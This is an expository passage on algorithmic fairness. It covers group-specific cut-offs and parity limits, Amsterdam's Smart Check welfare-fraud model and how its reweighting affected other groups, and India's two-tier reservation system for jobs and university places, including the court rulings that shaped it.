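The early proofs covered only a few kinds of equality. In 2026, *Fairness vs Performance* extended them to maximin, priority for the worse off, and minimum standards. It considers every possible decision rule and any single fairness score that depends only on each group's average benefit. The rules that best combine fairness with the decision-maker's own goal are always cut-offs, and these generally differ between groups.

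The proof works by swapping decisions within a group. If a rule isn't a cut-off, then within at least one group it passes over some people who have a higher chance of success than others it selects. The operator can change a few of these decisions so that the group's average benefit stays the same and the operator's result improves. The fairness score depends only on the averages, so it doesn't change. Such swaps remain possible until the rule becomes a cut-off.

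Some of these cut-offs select the people below them instead of those above. The paper gives an example with a treatment that helps sick patients and harms healthy ones by the same amount. Without any concern for fairness, the clinic treats people in both groups whose chance of being sick exceeds 33%. To narrow the gap in average benefit, it raises one group's cut-off to 42% and lowers the other's until it treats everybody in that group, including people who are almost certainly healthy. To narrow the gap further, it starts withholding treatment from the members of that group who are most likely to be sick. This is an extreme form of levelling down, and the proof shows that it achieves that kind of equality with the smallest sacrifice of the clinic's other goals. The clinic would have no reason to do this if it were required to provide a minimum benefit to each group instead.

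The paper also examined a training method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente that is never given the protected attribute. Using American census data, it sorted people into 25 bands by their estimated chance of having a high income and counted how many in each band the method selected. When the method was optimized only for accuracy, both groups had about the same cut-off. When it had to reduce the gap in selection rates to five percentage points, it selected people as if one group had a lower cut-off than the other, though neither cut-off was sharp. The other attributes evidently contained enough information to tell the groups apart.

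*Fairness vs Performance* calls this observation anecdotal because it comes from one dataset, but expects other methods to behave similarly. The hair-length example suggests the same. An operator who rejects openly setting separate cut-offs on principle may therefore get approximate ones without knowing it, though the law may not treat the two alike.

Cut-offs can't satisfy every criterion. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover rules that must meet two criteria at once, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) found a case in American credit scores where cut-offs were not enough. Under the most accurate rule, 91% of approved white borrowers and 79% of approved Black borrowers repaid. Among refused applicants, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people would have repaid. Equalising both rates between the groups required something other than a simple cut-off for white applicants and lowered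 accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. It also raised the share of refused applicants who would have repaid to 23% in both groups.

### People who belong to several groups

Limits protect only the groups that the office lists. If the office set a limit of 10 points each for migrants and for disabled applicants, system 1 would pass, because its average excess errors for them are 8 and about 5.4 points. Group Z, the disabled migrants, would have no protection.

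Listing more groups requires more rules. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) writes parity criteria as separate limits on rates and counts them. With a yes-or-no decision, four groups need eight limits for equal selection rates and 16 for equalised odds. Each additional group adds two limits for equal selection rates or four for equalised odds.

Overlap between groups is harder to handle with cut-offs than with limits, because each decision can use only one cut-off. If the lender's cut-off is 65% for migrants and 70% for disabled people, it has to decide which cut-off to apply to a disabled migrant. Choosing the lower figure assumes that the second disadvantage makes no difference, while adding the two reductions together assumes that the combined disadvantage is the sum of the two. The lender could calculate a separate cut-off for disabled migrants,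 but it would need outcome records for enough of them.

Repairing one attribute at a time may also harm people at the intersections, but the evidence is uncertain. In Tomar's census experiments, separate cut-offs often reduced a gap by race or by sex, but in 94% of those cases, either the gap between combinations of race and sex grew or the worst-served combination lost accuracy. However, most of these models had lost so much accuracy that no auditor following Tomar's rules would have chosen them. Among the 1.7% that stayed within one percentage point of the original accuracy, 62% showed one of these harms. Rerunning the original model produced a similar change 55% of the time, so the difference could be chance. The cut-offs did change which combination was worst off more often than reruns did, in 73% of the flagged cases compared with 58%.

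### When the number of places is fixed

With a fixed number of places, a parity rule may leave the operator no choice of cut-offs. In the loan example, once the lender requires equal true positive rates, the locals' cut-off determines the migrants', and the total of 1,120 loans then determines both. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses this reasoning to prove that, for almost any population, a policy that satisfies a causal version of parity is worse than some alternative from the point of view of every decision-maker the paper considers.

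The loss is greatest when the operator knows much more about one group. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows that maximin can then give most of the places to the group the operator knows least about. Equal opportunity does the same when base rates are equal.

Imagine two groups of 5,000 patients, each including 100 who are ill, with 100 specialist appointments to share between them. The first group's records are good and can be used to identify 100 patients with an 80% chance of being ill. The second group's records are useless, so every patient in it has an estimated 2% chance. Giving every appointment to the first group finds 80 ill people. Under equal opportunity, the first group gets two or three appointments and the second group gets the rest, which finds about four ill people in total.

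Bachmat and Livni Navon study two milder rules. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' results, weighted by group size, so doubling a small result counts as much as doubling a large one. Achievable equal opportunity compares each group's result with the result it would have had if it had received every place. In this example, both rules split the appointments 50–50 and find 41 ill people. Proportional fairness keeps at least half of the best possible result when there are two equally large groups and the scores are accurate. Achievable equal opportunity keeps at least a half with two groups, a third with three, and so on.

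Those guarantees make the milder rules safer for a clinic that must allocate appointments this week. But the second group still has 99 ill people whom nobody has found, and neither rule gives the clinic much reason to improve its records. Hardt and colleagues' argument applies to the longer term, because strict parity makes an operator bear the losses from its poor information, which gives it a reason to improve that information if it can. When the number of appointments is fixed, though, other patients bear those losses until the records improve.

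### Budgets, limits and cut-offs compared

| Device | What it guarantees | What it can hide | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate disparity budget | The combined figure stays below the cap | A severe loss to one group, and the weights in the formula | Usually each person's group and result in an audit sample |
| Per-group limit | No listed group does worse than its limit | The implied weights, and losses to unlisted or overlapping groups | The same, with enough people from every listed group |
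| Group-specific cut-off | Within a group, scores alone decide who comes first | A result that has drifted since the operator set the cut-offs | Scores and outcomes for each group, and each applicant's group at the time of the decision |

A budget based on the population-weighted mean needs even less data than the table suggests. For system 1, that mean is 3.5 points, which is the total error of 8.5% minus the 5% benchmark, so the office could calculate it without knowing anyone's group. This is useful for an office with no records of disability, but because the measure depends only on total error, it gives small groups little protection.

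None of the devices identifies the cause of a disparity. Hardt and colleagues construct two lending cases whose scores, groups and outcomes are statistically identical. In one, the score uses the applicant's group itself, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups. Many people would object only to the first score, but no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two cases.

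An office could combine the devices by setting a limit for every group, choosing the system with the lowest total error among those that meet the limits, and adopting separate cut-offs only if no common cut-off meets them. The limits should come first, because an office that started with a budget would choose system 1 on its population-weighted score before checking what happened to Z. The office should also decide in advance which limit to relax if it can't meet them all, because once that happens, Y and Z will each know what they stand to lose.

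## What happens to other groups when one disparity is repaired first

When an office repairs disparities one group at a time, results for the groups it hasn't reached yet may change, because retraining a model to help one group can alter everyone's scores. Amsterdam found this out with Smart Check, the welfare model it piloted in 2023.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing the Smart Check algorithm to take over the initial screening, hoping to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them.

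The model's 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited the system and explained its methods in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

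### Who was worse off?

Lighthouse published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken. The measures give different results because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had an application worth investigating. Those rates are close to those in the training data and far above 7%, so the table probably describes past investigations rather than ordinary applicants.

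The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly, and it thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an office only has to investigate the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the people it didn't flag had correct papers.

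But wrongly flagging an equal share of each group doesn't give innocent applicants equal risks. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the false positive rate would still have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had correct papers. So the choice of measure favoured Dutch applicants, who had the lower base rate, before the city had repaired anything.

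### Repairing nationality alone

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

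The city decided to correct the model only for nationality. Both kinds of weighting support starting there, because non-Western applicants faced the largest of these gaps and migrants had suffered most in a recent national scandal, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The city's bias analysis didn't check whether applicants had children, even though the scandal's victims were also parents.

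The engineers used reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = (share of records from the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

Suppose the training data contain 500 Western applicants, of whom 200 deserved investigation, and 500 non-Western applicants, of whom 300 did. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, 250 in each group would have deserved it. The formula gives a weight of 1.25 to Western applicants who deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who didn't, and 0.83 to everyone else. The model then learns as if half of each group had deserved investigation. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of these four combinations in the same directions.

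In the city's tests, the repair nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as intended. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected when base rates differ. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and that gap was wider after the repair.

In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That may have been true of the characteristics the city checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that fixing the disparity for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

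### What went wrong in the pilot

In the 2023 pilot, the reweighted model scored nearly 1,600 live applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November.

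The timing suggests that the reweighting did not cause all of this. In earlier tests, the reweighted model had already come close to parity by nationality, and men were still doing worse than women. The bias against Dutch applicants and women appeared only when the model was used on new applicants in the pilot. Unless the change was chance, the new applicants differed in some relevant way or investigators judged them differently. Reweighting may still have contributed, for instance by making the model more likely to flag applicants with features that were common among the new Dutch applicants. Testing this would require running the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications. The wider gap for full-time parents is better evidence that reweighting caused harm, because Lighthouse found it by comparing the model before and after the repair.

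The cut-off was a separate problem. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. More than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation, and among ordinary applicants this cut-off flagged too many people. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed that by raising the cut-off, but finds the new bias harder to explain. A higher cut-off would have reduced wrongful investigations overall, but it could have widened or narrowed the gap between women and men, depending on how each group's scores were spread.

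The fewer people the model wrongly flagged, the more easily chance could explain the 22% gap. If the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the women and 80 of the men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 293 women and 240 men instead, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

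The audit has other limits. European data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how reporters instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The city couldn't reproduce how it had split the data into training and test cases, and some of its results for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report. The totals also cover only one attribute at a time. If most full-time parents in the pilot were women, the gap between women and men could partly be a gap between parents and everyone else, and the totals can't separate the two.

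After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The model had treated the same two groups worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own.

### Who pays for a reweighting

Even on the attribute it targets, reweighting improves results for one group by worsening them for another. Ionescu and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of 10,000 people for each of several pairs of groups. Their examples are mostly medical, so the harm they worry about is a missed case. When a minority making up 20% of the population had the higher base rate (13.5% against 10%), the model missed 30.7% of the minority's cases before reweighting and 36.8% after. About three-quarters of the narrowing in the gap between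 the groups came from the minority doing worse. When the majority had the higher base rate, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by only two percentage points.

Small groups lose more because reweighting pulls each group's predicted risk towards the overall base rate. A large group mostly determines that rate, so its predictions barely move. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every simulated condition, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the small groups' losses.

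In a fraud check, being flagged is the burden, so the groups that lose are instead those with a low base rate, especially small ones. When the simulated minority had the lower base rate, the share of its members that the model flagged rose from 4.7% to 6.4%, but when the majority had the lower base rate, the flagged share of the majority rose only from 8.5% to 9.0%.

These figures don't transfer directly to Amsterdam. The simulated models had data on each person's group, while Smart Check could detect nationality only through other features. The simulations also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. If investigators had found more errors among migrants partly because they checked them more closely, lowering migrants' scores would have corrected a mistake, and the extra flags on Western applicants would be harder to call unfair.

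### How often the neglected attribute suffers

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, testing how repairing the gap on one attribute affects the gap on another. They applied 11 repair methods to five datasets, one each on income, reoffending and credit default and two on healthcare use, with four types of model and 20 repetitions. Each dataset had two protected attributes, either sex and race or sex and age. They repaired the gap on one and measured the gap on the other in three ways, which gave 120 scenarios for each method.

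The gap on the neglected attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. The table shows five of the methods. Its last column comes from a second experiment, which repaired both attributes together and measured the largest gap between any two intersectional groups, such as white men and non-white women.

| Repair method | Neglected attribute got worse | Got consistently worse | Largest intersectional gap narrowed when both repaired |
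|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Equalised-odds adjustment of decisions | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |
| MAAT, which combines a fair model with an accurate one | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |
| Reject option, which changes uncertain decisions | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial records | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 57.5% | 29.1% | 63.6% |

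Even a repair with no real effect on the neglected attribute would slightly widen the gap about half the time by chance, so the 57.5% is less alarming than it sounds. The third column is more informative because it counts only scenarios in which the worsening was statistically significant and had what Chen and colleagues call a large effect. Effect size here measures how consistently the repaired models did worse across the 20 repetitions, so a small but consistent loss can count as a large effect. On average, the methods caused such worsening in 29.1% of scenarios, but three of the 11 accounted for over 60% of those cases, and five each caused it in fewer than 5% of scenarios.

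Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used, was among the safest, but a method that rarely causes harm can still do so in a particular city, as it did for Amsterdam's parents. The differences in safety between methods suggest that the office's choice of method matters at least as much as its choice of which group to put first.

### Why repairing sex can worsen race

How the harm arises is easiest to see with the reject-option method, which takes decisions where the model's confidence is low and settles them in favour of the disadvantaged group. Suppose an employer interviews applicants from four equally large groups, and its engineers use this method to close the gap between men and women.

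| Share invited to interview | At first | Sex repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| White women | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Non-white men | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Non-white women | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Gap between men and women | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between white and non-white people | 10 points | 20 points | 0 |

White women and non-white men each have one advantage and one disadvantage, so their applications tend to be the uncertain ones. The method therefore moves interviews from non-white men to white women. This eliminates the gap by sex but doubles the gap by race, and non-white women, who were worst off, gain nothing.

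The solution in the last column closes both gaps while changing the same number of decisions. It takes interviews from white men and gives them to non-white women, which may reduce accuracy because the model's predictions about those applicants were more certain. Both solutions satisfy a rule that only requires equal results for men and women equally well. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview about her report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Hilde Weerts says of such rules that "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and that many may not serve the original reason for wanting equality.

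### Does correlation explain it?

If every woman in a dataset were non-white and every man white, repairing the sex disparity would also repair the race disparity. Chen and colleagues therefore expected repairing one disparity to worsen the other less often when the disadvantaged groups overlap more. Across their ten repair tasks, they found a correlation of −0.64 between the overlap of the two attributes and how often fairness worsened for the neglected one. In the credit data, where the disadvantaged groups overlapped least, fairness for the neglected attribute worsened in 76.5% of scenarios when the repair targeted age and 84.1% when it targeted sex. In the reoffending data, where they overlapped more, the figures were 33.3% for race and 40.9% for sex.

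The idea makes sense, but this is weak evidence for it. The ten tasks come from only five datasets, and the correlations between attributes were all close to zero, from −0.07 to 0.10. The two healthcare datasets had almost identical correlations, yet the neglected attribute got worse in an average of 69% of scenarios in one and 50% in the other, so something besides correlation must explain the difference.

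When two disadvantaged groups overlap, repairing the disparity for one can also hurt people who belong only to the other. Ferrara gives the example of women and people who care for children, two overlapping groups that both tend to earn less. A repair based only on gender may disadvantage men who care for children, because it treats them as members of the advantaged group even though they share one of the disadvantages that hold down women's pay.

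### Repairing several attributes together

Chen and colleagues found that repairing two attributes at once lowered accuracy by 2.4% on average, compared with 2.1% for one, though they had expected a much larger difference. The gap was clearer in the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are right. F1 fell by 1.7% with two attributes and 0.8% with one. Reweighting lowered accuracy by only 0.2% in either case, and its F1 score rose slightly when it handled both attributes.

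Later work broadly agrees that the harm to other groups depends on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) again repaired bias for either sex or race and measured the effect on the other. Five methods, including two versions of the paper's own, worsened bias for the unrepaired attribute by no more than 5%, while Fair-SMOTE and a newer method called FairGenerate worsened it much more. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, summarise two healthcare studies from 2025. In one, the harm depended on the method and, most of all, on correlations between attributes. In the other, repairing several attributes together gave more balanced improvements.

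Paraschou and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender stereotypes, then tested them on questions about nine attributes. Overall accuracy improved on every attribute in all three models, but this hid some losses on the half of the questions that are deliberately ambiguous. Such a question might describe a male and a female teacher and ask which is the good one, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. On these questions, all three models got worse at avoiding stereotypes about physical appearance, and one also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. The training and test questions came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in ordinary conversation.

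It may also be possible to repair one disparity without taking anything from the advantaged group. *Software Fairness Dilemma*, by a team that shares members with Chen's, applied one of the best repair methods only to disadvantaged groups. Those groups kept their gains, the advantaged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The share of people who got a favourable decision was about one percentage point higher than when the repair was applied to everyone. A welfare office willing to miss a few more errors could do something similar by sparing some applicants a check without checking others instead, but a lender with a fixed number of loans couldn't.

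Repairing one group's disparity first can harm the groups still waiting. Instead of accepting worse results for parents, Amsterdam could have reweighted its training data for nationality, sex and parenthood together. With two categories for each attribute, the 3,400 training cases would have averaged about 210 per combination of group and outcome, though the rarest combinations would have had far fewer. This would have required records of all three attributes, and the repair might not have held when the applicants changed in the pilot. An office that can make only one repair can still compare every group's results before and after it on the same applications, and reject the repair if it pushes another group past the limit set for that group.

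## India's reserved jobs and university places: a ranking written into an allocation procedure

India's Constitution and courts have largely settled which disadvantages come first in allocating government jobs and public university places, a choice Amsterdam's officials made for themselves, and they openly give some forms of disadvantage a stronger claim than others. Applicants compete on a merit score, usually from an exam, and the state reserves places for named groups in two tiers. The stronger tier, vertical reservation, covers categories of caste, tribe and income. The weaker tier, horizontal reservation, covers women, disabled people and a few others, such as former soldiers and people from hill areas.

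| Vertical category | Share of places | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes | 15% | Dalits, whom others called "untouchables" |
| Scheduled Tribes | 7.5% | Ethnic minorities who faced similar exclusion |
| Other Backward Classes | 27% | Many lower castes, about half of the population |
| Economically Weaker Sections | 10% | People outside the first three categories with an annual income below 800,000 rupees |
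| Open | 40.5% | Anyone |

*Designing Direct Matching Mechanisms for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action* (Aygün and Turhan, 2020) traces the history of the first three categories. Parliament added the fourth in 2019. People who belong to none of the four make up the general category.

### Why caste has the stronger claim

The two tiers come from *Indra Sawhney and Ors. v. Union of India and Ors* (1992), a nine-judge decision of the Supreme Court of India. Article 16(1) of the Constitution guarantees equal opportunity in public employment, and Article 16(4) expressly allows the state to reserve posts for "backward" classes that it considers under-represented. The judges based vertical reservations for castes and tribes on Article 16(4) and horizontal reservations for disabled people on Article 16(1).

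This gives the ranking a legal basis, but it doesn't explain why caste should come first. The usual explanation is a form of the repair argument, since Indian society barred Dalits from common goods and confined them to menial work for generations. But women and disabled people have also long been excluded, so history alone can't explain why their claims rank lower.

The tiers differ in how they count group members who win places on their scores alone. Suppose the state reserves 15 of 100 places for Scheduled Castes and five of their members win open places on their scores. Those five don't count against the 15, so the Scheduled Castes end up with 20 places. A horizontal reservation, by contrast, is only a guaranteed minimum. If at least 15 places must go to women and five women win places on their scores, the state needs to add only ten more.

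The judges wrote that caste reservations "do not operate like a communal reservation", which would confine each community to its own share. *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* (Aygün and Turhan, 2023) explains why officials fill the open places first. The strongest members of a reserved category then take open places, and the reserved places go to people who might otherwise have got no place.

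### Eight applicants for four jobs

Suppose eight people apply for four jobs at an office. Three of the jobs are open, and at least one of those three must go to a woman. The fourth is reserved for Scheduled Castes ("SC" in the table). The last three columns show who gets which job under three procedures.

| Applicant | Score | Current procedure | Reserved job filled first | Old procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
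| A, general, man | 95 | Open | Open | Open |
| B, SC, man | 92 | Open | Reserved | Open |
| C, general, man | 90 | – | Open | – |
| D, general, man | 88 | – | – | – |
| E, SC, man | 84 | Reserved | – | Reserved |
| F, SC, man | 81 | – | – | – |
| G, SC, woman | 78 | Open, as a woman | Open, as a woman | – |
| H, general, woman | 74 | – | – | Open, as a woman |

The current procedure has three steps:

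1. The office lists the three highest scorers, A, B and C, for the open jobs.
2. It checks the list for women and finds none. It removes C, the lowest-scoring man on the list, and adds G, the highest-scoring woman among the remaining applicants.
3. It gives the reserved job to E, the highest-scoring remaining applicant from a Scheduled Caste.

Without reservations, the office would have hired A, B, C and D. The two tiers together give E and G the jobs that would have gone to C and D.

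If the office instead fills the reserved job first, B takes it, because he has the highest score among the Scheduled Caste applicants. The open list becomes A, C and D, and then G replaces D. Compared with the current procedure, C gains a job and E loses one, although the categories, the number of reserved jobs and the scores are all the same. Although this procedure serves the Scheduled Castes first, it cuts their jobs from three to two, because the reserved job goes to B, who would have won an open one.

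### Women barred from places for women

The Supreme Court of India did not explain in *Indra Sawhney* how to combine the two tiers. It took up the question in *Anil Kumar Gupta* (1995), after a dispute over reservations in the state of Uttar Pradesh. The state had reserved 65% of seats, and 30% of the seats within each category were for women. The court recommended applying horizontal minimums separately inside each vertical category, including the open one, and described a procedure for doing so.

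Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary*, show that the procedure was flawed because only women from the general category could make up the shortfall when too few women had won open places on their scores. In the example, the office would pass over G, with 78 points, and hire H, with 74. G can't get the reserved job either, because E has a higher score. A rule meant to help disadvantaged people thus selects a woman from the more privileged group over a higher-scoring woman from the less privileged one.

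G could have won the job by hiding her caste, since applicants don't have to declare it. But Sönmez and Yenmez describe a case in Maharashtra in which two applicants had not claimed any caste benefit. The authorities asked for their school-leaving certificates, learned their caste from these and refused to consider them for open places reserved for women. In other cases, women lost access to those places even though their own category had no reserved places.

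Courts had defended the exclusion as a way to stop reserved categories from getting too many places. Scheduled Caste applicants do get three of the four jobs under the current procedure, compared with two under the old one. But G wins her job as the highest-scoring woman in a competition open to all women, not through a caste reservation. The old procedure in effect reserved places for the general category, which had no basis in the Constitution.

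This led to a great deal of litigation. By June 2021, a search for "horizontal reservation" found 2,067 cases in the Supreme Court and state high courts. The courts' rulings conflicted. In 2016 the Allahabad High Court accused Uttar Pradesh of fraud on constitutional principles for letting women from reserved categories take open places for women when it filled more than 4,000 police posts. The same month, the Bombay High Court sided with a Scheduled Caste pharmacist who objected that lower-scoring women had got open places for women.

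The case that settled the matter, *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020), also concerned police recruitment. According to Puneeth's *Supreme Court strikes down policy of excluding the reserved community from competing*, two women from reserved communities challenged the state's selection of constables, which began in 2013. Three Supreme Court judges held that open places, including those set aside for women, are open to candidates from every category. A woman from a reserved category who qualifies for an open place must receive it, which leaves her category's reserved place for the next person on its list.

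The judges left the exact procedure to the authorities but endorsed one that the Gujarat High Court had set out four months earlier. In the Gujarat court's illustration, 51 posts are open and 17 of them must go to women. If only ten women are among the 51 highest scorers, the seven women with the next-highest scores replace the seven lowest-scoring men on the list, whatever the women's category. The Madhya Pradesh High Court (2022) cites another Supreme Court judgment, from December 2021, that relied on *Saurav Yadav*.

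Sönmez and Yenmez had proposed the same procedure in 2019. They later proved that when nobody has more than one horizontal trait, it is the only one that meets four conditions:

- No place stays empty while an eligible applicant goes without one.
- The minimums are met as far as the pool of applicants allows.
- A lower-scoring applicant beats an eligible higher-scoring one only when a minimum requires it.
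- Nobody uses up a reserved place if they qualify for an open one, whether by score alone or through a minimum.

The judges had imposed all four, so in effect they chose a procedure, though they said they were leaving the choice to others. Their decision also shifted places between groups. No general-category applicant gains from the switch to the new procedure, and if there are enough applicants, the reserved categories together get at least as many places as before.

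### One person, two minimums

The proof does not cover a disabled woman, who has two horizontal traits. The law does not specify whether she counts towards the minimum for women, the minimum for disabled people or both. Suppose an office has two open jobs and must hire at least one woman and one disabled person. The applicants, from highest to lowest score, are a disabled woman, a non-disabled man, a non-disabled woman and a disabled man. The disabled woman gets a job under every rule, but who gets the second job depends on how the office counts her.

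| Rule | Who gets the second job |
|---|---|
| She counts towards both minimums | The non-disabled man |
| She counts towards one, and the office fills the women's minimum first | The disabled man |
| She counts towards one, and the office fills the disability minimum first | The non-disabled woman |

Filling a group's minimum first doesn't favour that group. If the office starts with women, it counts the disabled woman towards the women's minimum and then has to find another disabled person, whereas if it starts with disabled people, it has to find another woman. A fixed order can also needlessly leave a minimum unmet. Suppose the disabled man weren't in the pool. An office that started with women would find nobody left for the disability minimum and would hire the non-disabled man, even though the two women could have met both minimums.

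Sönmez and Yenmez would count each person once but drop the fixed order. At each step, their procedure picks the highest-scoring remaining applicant whose addition lets the chosen group fill more of the minimum places, and it can move people already chosen from one minimum to another. Here it hires the two women. Many Indian authorities already announce a separate number of places for each combination of vertical category and horizontal trait, which implies that each person counts once. The state of Odisha instead requires each person to count towards every minimum they qualify for.

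*Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (Aygün and Turhan, 2019 working paper, revised November 2026) defends Odisha's method for cases where one group lies wholly inside another. A 2016 law reserves 4% of government jobs for disabled people, including 1% for people who are blind or have low vision. With 100 jobs, if people count towards both minimums, the state must hire at least four disabled people, including at least one who is blind or has low vision. If each person counts only once, it must hire at least five, because the 1% is added to the 4% instead of being part of it, as the law describes.

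For nested groups like these, Aygün and Turhan propose filling the innermost minimum first. The state would pick the highest-scoring blind applicant, count that person towards the four, and add the three highest-scoring disabled people who remain. It would then fill the other 96 jobs by score. They prove that no other selection that meets the minimums is better on merit. If this selection and any other are each ranked by score, the person at every rank in this one scores at least as high as the person at the same rank in the other.

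They present the choice between counting rules as a trade-off between merit and affirmative action. Counting each person towards every minimum they qualify for keeps the selection closer to the order of scores, while counting each person only once guarantees places to more members of the protected groups. Under either rule, an office can meet its minimums for women and for disabled people without hiring any disabled women.

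Women and disabled people overlap, but neither group contains the other, so counting a disabled woman towards both minimums can mean that another applicant loses a job when she withdraws, even though she was a stronger competitor. In the example, the non-disabled man gets the second job because the disabled woman has met both minimums. If she withdraws, the office has to hire the non-disabled woman and the disabled man instead. When several employers hire at once, this can leave no stable outcome, meaning that under any allocation some applicants and employers would rather be matched with each other. An employer whose software draws up shortlists with minimum numbers for several groups would have to settle the same questions about counting and order.

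### Objections to the two tiers

One objection is that the tiers rank categories that contain people in very different positions. Aygün and Turhan (2020) describe Scheduled Castes and Tribes as deprived almost without exception, but say that some castes among the Other Backward Classes own land, hold influential positions and no longer count as disadvantaged. Under the tiers, a member of such a caste may have a stronger claim to a job than a poor disabled person from the general category. India limits the problem by excluding the better-off "creamy layer" of the Other Backward Classes from their reservations, so eligibility depends on present disadvantage as well as group membership.

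The rules also rank groups within the upper tier. *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action* (Aygün and Turhan, 2023) explains that places reserved for Scheduled Castes and Tribes can't go to anyone else, even if they stay empty. At public universities, unfilled places for Other Backward Classes go to other applicants. In 2008 the Supreme Court suggested that the cut-off for Other Backward Classes should be no more than ten marks below the general category's.

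That suggestion makes one group's places depend on another group's scores. In Aygün and Turhan's example, a university gives its one open place to a general-category applicant with 100 marks and its two places for Other Backward Classes to applicants with 91 and 90. If a new general-category applicant with 102 takes the open place, the lower cut-off can't fall below 92. Both applicants from the Other Backward Classes then lose their places, one to the applicant with 100 and the other to a general-category applicant with 98 whom the university had previously turned down.

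Reservation can also carry a stigma. In a survey at an engineering institute reported in the 2020 paper, 21% of students from Scheduled Castes and Tribes found their fellow students hostile, compared with none from the general category. Some people who qualify for reserved places therefore compete only for open ones. The stigma is a drawback of naming groups openly, but hiding the preference might not remove it, since classmates can often guess a person's caste from their surname.

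A defender of the two tiers can point out that the upper tier works only if each person belongs to at most one category. Castes meet this requirement, but sex and disability cut across all of them. If women had their own vertical category, a Dalit woman would have to choose between two reserved lists, or the state would need a rule for assigning her to one. Placing women's minimums inside each caste category avoids this and ensures that some of the places go to women from the lowest castes. But to prevent the same overlap, Parliament limited the income category to people outside the other three, so a poor Dalit can't use a reservation meant for the poor.

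## What discrimination law ranks and forbids

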